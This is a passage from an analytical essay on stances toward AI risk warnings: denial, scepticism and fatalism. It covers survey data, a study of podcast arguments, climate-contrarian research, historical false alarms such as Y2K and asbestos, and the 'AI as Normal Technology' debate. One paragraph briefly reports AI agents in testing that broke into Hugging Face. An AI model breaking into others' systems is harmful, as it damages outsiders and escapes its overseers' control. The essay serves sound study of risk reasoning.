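He also asked how well respondents knew AI safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this term at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared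 with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field concludes that unfamiliarity is strongly associated with low concern and suggests that it may explain some of the scepticism, but his figures support a weaker claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks is −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Much of that correlation could come from the ten or so safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else. They may also have learned the terms because they were worried.

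Field's own experiment gives another reason for doubt. He randomly assigned each participant to read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings hardly changed anyone's opinions. If people were unconcerned mainly because they hadn't heard the arguments, reading one should have had some effect. But a single passage is little exposure, and only 87 people got past this stage of the survey.

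Experts also explain their reasons in public debate. *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, analyses eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. It uses language models to break each guest's case down into premises and compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. The models then search for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

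About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were over causes and effects, 26 per cent were over forecasts, and 11 per cent were over values. Only 19 per cent were over present facts, although factual claims made up nearly 39 per cent of the premises. In arguments about jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were over forecasts. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed over whether a relationship with a machine counts as friendship, but there were too few of these arguments to rule out chance.

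Over a third of the Americans who rejected the 2023 statement cited other priorities, whereas podcast guests mostly argue about how AI will behave and how quickly it will improve. These are questions about p, and evidence can change a person's mind about them, so many of the optimists may well be sceptics rather than deniers. But the interviewer had asked the guests about AI, so they had little reason to bring up other priorities such as malaria. Language models also did nearly all of the analysis, and two people checked the arguments extracted for a sample of 30 speakers.

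### From denial to other arguments

If the evidence for a danger grows, people might give up denial and find another reason to do nothing. We can look for this shift in decades of records of the climate change debate. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, trained a computer model to recognise such claims in 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs.

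In the early years, the think tanks attacked climate solutions about as often as they attacked climate science and scientists. Solutions became their main target after 2008 and remained so. The timing suggests that politics mattered more than evidence. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions, over 40 per cent of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies are harmful. The blogs changed less, writing more about policy over time but still devoting most of their claims to the science and the scientists.

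An earlier study by two of the same researchers found the reverse for think tanks. According to a summary by Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, they expected the argument to move on to policy and were surprised that science denial had become relatively more common. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different categories. The earlier study had one category for science and one for policy, while the later study separates the claim that warming isn't happening from accusations that scientists are biased or corrupt. Those accusations remained common among think tanks even as outright denial of warming became rare.

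Records of Congress show a similar mixture. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* that the proportion of speeches criticising the cost of climate solutions grew between 1994 and 2023. But *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identifying Partisan Framing of Climate Change*, which covers 1987 to 2017, finds that Republicans increasingly used the language of denial, especially around the phrase "global warming". Both can be true, because a party can increasingly deny a problem and also complain more about the cost of solving it. By 2021, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), conservative members' messages on X tended to stress economic costs, question whether action was feasible or assign responsibility to other countries.

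Many of the arguments that did move away from denial moved to C, which the four stances don't cover. Some moved to "others should go first", and some to doubts about feasibility, which are closer to fatalism.

None of this shows that individuals changed their minds. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators deny a danger and 40 object to the cost of dealing with it, and that ten years later the numbers are 30 and 70. Thirty deniers may have switched arguments, or they may have retired and been replaced by 30 people who had never denied the danger. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell which happened. The Center for American Progress, which campaigns for climate action, compared what particular members of Congress said in different years and found some who had moved from denial to other arguments. By 2020, for example, a Representative Davis was complaining that world leaders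 let China pollute. But an advocacy group had good reason to pick such cases, and a politician can change his argument without changing his opinion.

For AI, the podcast interviews would be a place to start, because they run from 2018 to 2026 and some guests appeared more than once.

### Holding several stances at once

People also combine stances. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate those risks. These add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than some people claim and still deserve attention. But classifying these respondents by only one of their answers would put them in the wrong category.

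Short answers conceal such combinations. Among the Americans who rejected the 2023 statement, only 1.5 per cent said both that AI won't cause extinction and that it isn't a threat yet. If the two themes were unrelated, about 5 per cent would have mentioned both (0.234 × 0.216, the shares who mentioned each). People who write a single sentence in a survey box usually give one reason, though some may hold only one of the two views.

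People can also combine arguments. Lamb and colleagues give the example of blaming climate change on population growth. Those who do this treat emissions per person as impossible to change, which is close to fatalism, and then assign responsibility to the countries where the population is growing fastest.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, is hard to classify for a similar reason. Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity as zero, which looks like denial. But the podcast study shows that much of his argument is about s, the chance that others will remove the danger, and that he gives reasons for expecting them to. He expects AI to develop gradually, defences to appear as they have for earlier technologies, and personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

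A single estimate of the chance of doom can't separate these views. Someone who thinks doom is 1 per cent likely even if nobody does anything more will answer "1 per cent". So will someone who thinks it is 20 per cent likely without further action but is 95 per cent confident that others will prevent it.

Answers can therefore depend heavily on how a question is worded and who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, before hearing the speakers, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. The Harvard question added a note about AI developing "unimpeded", which may have led people to leave out the chance that others would prevent the disaster. The audience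 had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so its answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

Asking about the danger twice, with and without precautions, is more informative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, they rated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That is a much lower bar than extinction, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The experts put 18 of the risks above 10 per cent if business continued as usual, but only five, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power, if practical precautions were taken. So these experts aren't fatalists about most AI risks.

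## What evidence separates the stances from reasoned judgement

People who dismiss a warning can usually list earlier ones where the predicted harm never happened, while people who believe it can list earlier ones that the authorities ignored, with serious consequences. Neither list shows how often warnings are right, or how often they need to be right to justify acting on them.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

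The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained only cases in which authorities failed to act on a warning. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for a later volume. They gathered 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting, and most of these came from a handful of works.

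The researchers counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. They consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national agencies, then scientific journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
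| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The false positives were saccharin, which American regulators wrongly believed to cause cancer in people; a vaccination campaign against swine flu; delays in approving irradiated food; and a decision to plant extra corn to guard against a blight that did little damage the following year. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

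The count of four out of 88 leaves out false alarms that didn't lead a regulator to restrict anything, so it isn't the overall rate of false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and most of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding, but by then fewer British parents were vaccinating their children. This false alarm did harm, but it isn't among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

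The uncertain cases matter even more. Of the 64 cases, only 32 received a clear verdict of real or false, and 4 of those were false. If the 32 uncertain cases also turned out to be false, the share of false cases would rise from one in eight to more than half (36 of 64).

Some of the 28 "real" risks are also open to dispute. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the review (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) for sometimes treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. This could make a non-existent risk look real. An opinion piece from the Cambridge Network adds that "high confidence" was the reviewers' subjective judgement. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but doubt that this would change the overall picture.

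The review is most useful as a check on people who compile lists of false alarms, whose lists included acid rain, global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. It can't show what share of all warnings are sound, because such lists would leave out warnings that everybody accepted and false alarms that nobody wrote about.

### Asbestos and the famine that didn't come

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A few years later, a London doctor told a government committee about a patient who had said, before dying of lung disease, that the nine others from his workroom were already dead. The government did not commission a proper survey of asbestos workers until the late 1920s. It found scarring in the lungs of about a quarter of those examined, and Parliament introduced dust controls soon afterwards. Researchers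 linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned the last kind of asbestos still permitted in 1999. Mesothelioma can take 40 years to appear, and it was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain in the early 2020s.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes begun by then. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average person has more to eat.

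New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests in Asia, so Ehrlich's supporters could say that people averted the danger. But Indian farmers were planting the new wheat before the book came out, and Ehrlich had said that no such effort could prevent the famine. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who worked on the book with him, wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was being too optimistic about the future. Population growth does put pressure on land and water, and a later food crisis remains possible, but treating the failure of a dated forecast as a minor matter of timing is alarmism.

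Deane's evidence in 1898 was thin, and a reasonable official might have doubted it. Later evidence distinguished her warning from Ehrlich's, as each new study of asbestos workers made the danger look worse, while repeated good harvests made his forecast less likely.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing the fault. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had raised a false alarm.

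A precaution that works removes the most obvious evidence that it was needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose you think a danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and that a real danger would cause visible damage nine times out of ten if nobody did anything. If people do nothing and no damage occurs, you should lower your estimate to about 9 per cent. If they instead take a precaution that would prevent the damage nine times out of ten, and no damage occurs, you should lower it only to 48 per cent, because damage was unlikely whether or not the danger was real.

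Common definitions of a false alarm don't account for warnings that lead people to prevent the event. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, defines a false alarm as an event that was warned about but didn't occur. That works for storms, because a warning doesn't change the weather. But it would make every successful repair of the year 2000 problem look like proof that the repair was unnecessary.

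Places that prepared little offer a way around the paradox. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet had few serious failures. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was wasted, citing the experience of these countries and of small businesses that did almost nothing.

The comparison is fair only if the countries had similar computers and similar help. Suppose one country has 1,000 vulnerable systems and repairs 95 per cent of them, so 50 fail. Another relies less on computers and has only 200 vulnerable systems. It does nothing itself, but its foreign suppliers send updates that repair 80 per cent, so 40 fail. The country that did nothing has fewer failures, although preparation prevented 950 in the other. Late starters could also copy repairs that others had already developed and fix minor faults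 after they appeared.

Even so, the quiet new year in Italy and Russia is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, such as a worldwide collapse of banking and electricity. A fault that could do that should have caused serious trouble in countries that had prepared so much less. But the fault was real. In Sheffield, it made a hospital computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. Engineers also had evidence that didn't depend on how the new year went, because they had set the clocks forward on test machines and seen some fail. The year 2000 problem was therefore a real danger that people largely averted, though some exaggerated it and probably overspent.

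### How often a warning has to be right

In the worked example used throughout, a precaution costs 2 and saves 100 if the danger is real (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5), so it is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 2 per cent chance of being real. If only one of 20 warnings is right, acting on all of them costs 40 and saves 100. If only one of 100 is right, acting on all of them costs 200 and still saves only 100.

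Someone who acted on all 20 warnings would be wrong 19 times and still be better off overall. A long list of false alarms therefore doesn't show that people were foolish to act, unless it also shows that real dangers were too rare, or the precautions too expensive, to justify acting. Hrudey and Leiss (2003) point out in *Risk management and precaution* that anyone who screens evidence for hazards will inevitably produce both false positives and false negatives. The choice of threshold determines how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other.

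A warning that doesn't justify a precaution may still justify an investigation. Suppose a study costing 0.5 can show whether a warning is right. For the 100 warnings, the studies cost 50 and the one necessary precaution costs 2, so the net gain is 48, compared with a loss of 100 from acting on every warning. Even if the studies were wrong one time in ten, the expected gain would be about 18. Physicists investigated in this way when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, while British officials took three decades to investigate the warnings about asbestos.

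To use a track record in this way, people have to decide which earlier warnings resemble the new one. Warnings about AI resemble those of scientists who worried about their own field, such as the biologists who met at Asilomar. They also resemble predictions that civilisation would end by a particular date, which have a very poor record. People who choose the comparison afterwards can get whatever answer they want. The 88 cases don't settle the matter either. Even if Cox were right about half of the 28 "real" risks, the other 14 would be 16 per cent of the list, far above 2 per cent. But most of those risks were small compared with the catastrophes people fear from AI, and the precautions had very different costs.

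A precaution may itself do harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule of always guarding against possible harm is paralysing, because it also forbids the precautions. In early 1976, for example, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Officials knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so a vaccine that would prevent half of such a loss was worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent.

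No pandemic came, and health workers had vaccinated 40 million people when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner put its frequency at one case per 100,000 to 200,000 among the vaccinated, and less than one per million among everyone else. Including lawsuits, the programme cost about $224 million, which would raise the break-even chance to between 11 and 12 per cent before counting the injuries. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have avoided the injuries but risked delivering the vaccine too late, as had happened in 1957.

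The rule counts such harm as part of C. If the precaution that costs 2 also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 200, C rises to 6 and the threshold to 6 per cent. Warnings of a kind that is right 5 per cent of the time then no longer justify that precaution, though they may justify a safer one. American regulators found a safer precaution for nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. They made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, rather than banning nitrites.

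A government must also divide the same money among many warnings. If it could gain 8 by spending its last 2 on malaria, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to 8 per cent.

Enormous losses create the opposite difficulty by lowering the threshold. If L is a billion instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to one in 50 million, and no track record can show whether a class of warnings is right that often. People can also invent equally speculative stories on either side, for example that AI might destroy humanity or that it might stop a plague that would otherwise have done so. The rule is no help in such cases until somebody finds evidence that makes one story more likely. Most people who warn about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities, though. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent, although this is an opinion rather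 than a measured frequency.

### Bad motives and false claims

*Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) reviews how researchers judge whether somebody is deliberately misleading the public about climate policy. Most use one of three criteria. Interest covers material or ideological ties to groups that the policy would harm. Behaviour covers votes, investments and other acts, especially those that contradict the person's statements. Track record covers past ties of this kind and past efforts to deny the problem or obstruct action.

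Lamb and Mattila suggest asking three more questions. Does the speaker make many weak arguments at once? Does the speaker leave it unclear whether any action is needed? Is the speaker a professional communicator, who can be expected to know the effect of a message? One "yes" is inconclusive, but several make good faith less plausible. Lamb and Mattila distinguish intent, which observers can infer from people's actions, from motive, which observers can't see. They also admit that judging intent is "a subjective and imprecise exercise".

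These criteria can't show that a claim is false, because anyone applying them already assumes the claim is misleading and judges only whether the speaker means to mislead. An honest sceptic employed by an oil company would score badly on the interest criterion even if their doubts were correct.

A bad motive can make a statement worthless as evidence without making it evidence for the opposite. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a product is dangerous, and its manufacturer would call it safe whether or not it was. When the manufacturer calls it safe, you learn nothing about the product, so your estimate should stay at 20 per cent. Raising it to 40 because the manufacturer is greedy would be a mistake. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of an American asbestos company, wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The letter is damning about Simpson,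 but it was the damage to workers' lungs that showed asbestos kills.

Both sides in the dispute over the 88 cases question motives. Hansen and Tickner suggest that companies and think tanks may have deliberately promoted claims of overregulation. The Cambridge Network piece calls the European Environment Agency "an organisation with a mission" because of its links with environmental groups. Either suspicion may be correct, and both are good reasons to check the other side's work, but neither is evidence about whether saccharin causes cancer.

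### Four questions for both sides

Four questions help distinguish a reasoned judgement from one of the stances. They apply equally to people who are worried and people who aren't.

1. Which quantity do they dispute, and on what grounds?
2. What would change their mind?
3. How have their earlier predictions turned out?
4. Does their conduct fit their belief?

Someone who says that AI agents will be too unreliable to run a power station until at least 2035 has made a claim about p that others can examine. "AI is overhyped" and "we're all doomed" don't answer the question about quantities.

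A useful answer to the question of what would change someone's mind is something that could happen before the harm does. A person who will believe in the danger only after an AI kills a million people would change their mind too late to help. Someone who would relax only after superintelligent machines had behaved well for a century has also chosen evidence that would come too late to be useful. People sometimes change their minds in public. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that by 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from malicious use.

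Earlier predictions should be used carefully as evidence because a single result can be luck. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over ten years. They lost, but economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods since 1900. A forecaster who attaches probabilities to many predictions is easier to judge. If the probabilities are accurate, about one in ten of the events they call 10 per cent likely should happen.

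Conduct shows whether people believe what they say, not whether it is true. Ehrlich had a vasectomy after one child, so he was evidently sincere about population growth, but his famine forecast was wrong. Acting against a stated belief doesn't always prove insincerity, since many smokers know that smoking may kill them.

### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes perhaps the best-known case for lower concern about AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people remaining in control.

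"AI as Normal Technology" bases its case mostly on the time it takes to turn new AI methods into useful products and for those products to become widely used. Both steps are slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

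Narayanan and Kapoor therefore dispute p for the next few decades. They also dispute C, because they think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Their proposals fit these beliefs. They recommend doing research to reduce uncertainty and making society more resilient to many kinds of shocks.

They also say they have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a good measure. If it was 2 per cent in 2024 and doubles every year, it will reach 16 per cent by 2027 and pass half in 2029. If it doubles every five years, it will be only about 3 per cent in 2027. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is much weaker evidence against their view, because they argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness at work.

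Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals such as doctors were already using chatbots without waiting for institutional approval, and that AI able to do its own research could get around many of the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor answered some common misreadings in a guide to their essay later that year. Members of both camps then wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be one. This agreement makes clear what would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, although people may disagree about whether a given system counts as strong AGI.

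The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. This counts against the essay's view that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, and that the speed at which developers improve their methods therefore matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in was a failure of ordinary computer security and did limited damage, but it still shows that a system can harm outsiders before anyone deploys it.

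A more general weakness is that the essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome but gives no probabilities for the alternatives. Decisions about precautions depend on the bad outcomes, even if they are unlikely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent if AI is a normal technology and 20 per cent if it isn't. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that it is normal should put the overall chance at 4.4 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent threshold. They would have to be more than 92 per cent sure for the overall chance to fall below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about C matters here, because a precaution that did great damage in the normal case would need a higher threshold. A precaution that imposed little burden, such as reporting incidents, would not.

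Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore sceptics who support their low concern with reasons that others can check. A reader who cites their title as a reason to ignore the subject has missed their call for resilience and is closer to complacency.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who share this view want more attention for harms such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost privacy. Their main complaint is that attention is limited and talk of extinction uses it up. That could be true even if the danger of extinction were real, so the claim isn't denial.

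In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

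The warnings of extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. If the warnings had distracted people from immediate harms, that belief should have fallen.

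One result in the second experiment favours the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40, so a reduction as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

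The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. They didn't measure how legislators spend their time, what foundations fund or what newspapers print, which is where critics think the distraction occurs. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

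Swoboda and colleagues look at those institutions by breaking the argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, more power for technology executives over policy, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI instead of present AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

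Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives in other industries have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

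This evidence is suggestive rather than systematic. A handful of laws can show that legislators didn't ignore present harms, but not how many more they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the examples, which is easy because they are public.

Some versions of the complaint are harder to test because a survey of Americans and Britons can't resolve them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether extinction should rank as the most important risk, and asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries frame the problem that way.

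The critics' conduct is easier to judge than their claim. Timnit Gebru, who calls talk of extinction a diversion, had spent years studying bias in AI systems, so her work fits her belief. An executive who dismissed future harms by pointing to present ones, and then lobbied against rules on present harms, would be hard to believe. Testing whether talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms requires better data. Researchers could count the grants, parliamentary hours and news articles devoted to bias, privacy and deepfakes before and after the 2023 statement on extinction, and compare countries where the statement received a lot of coverage with countries where it received little.
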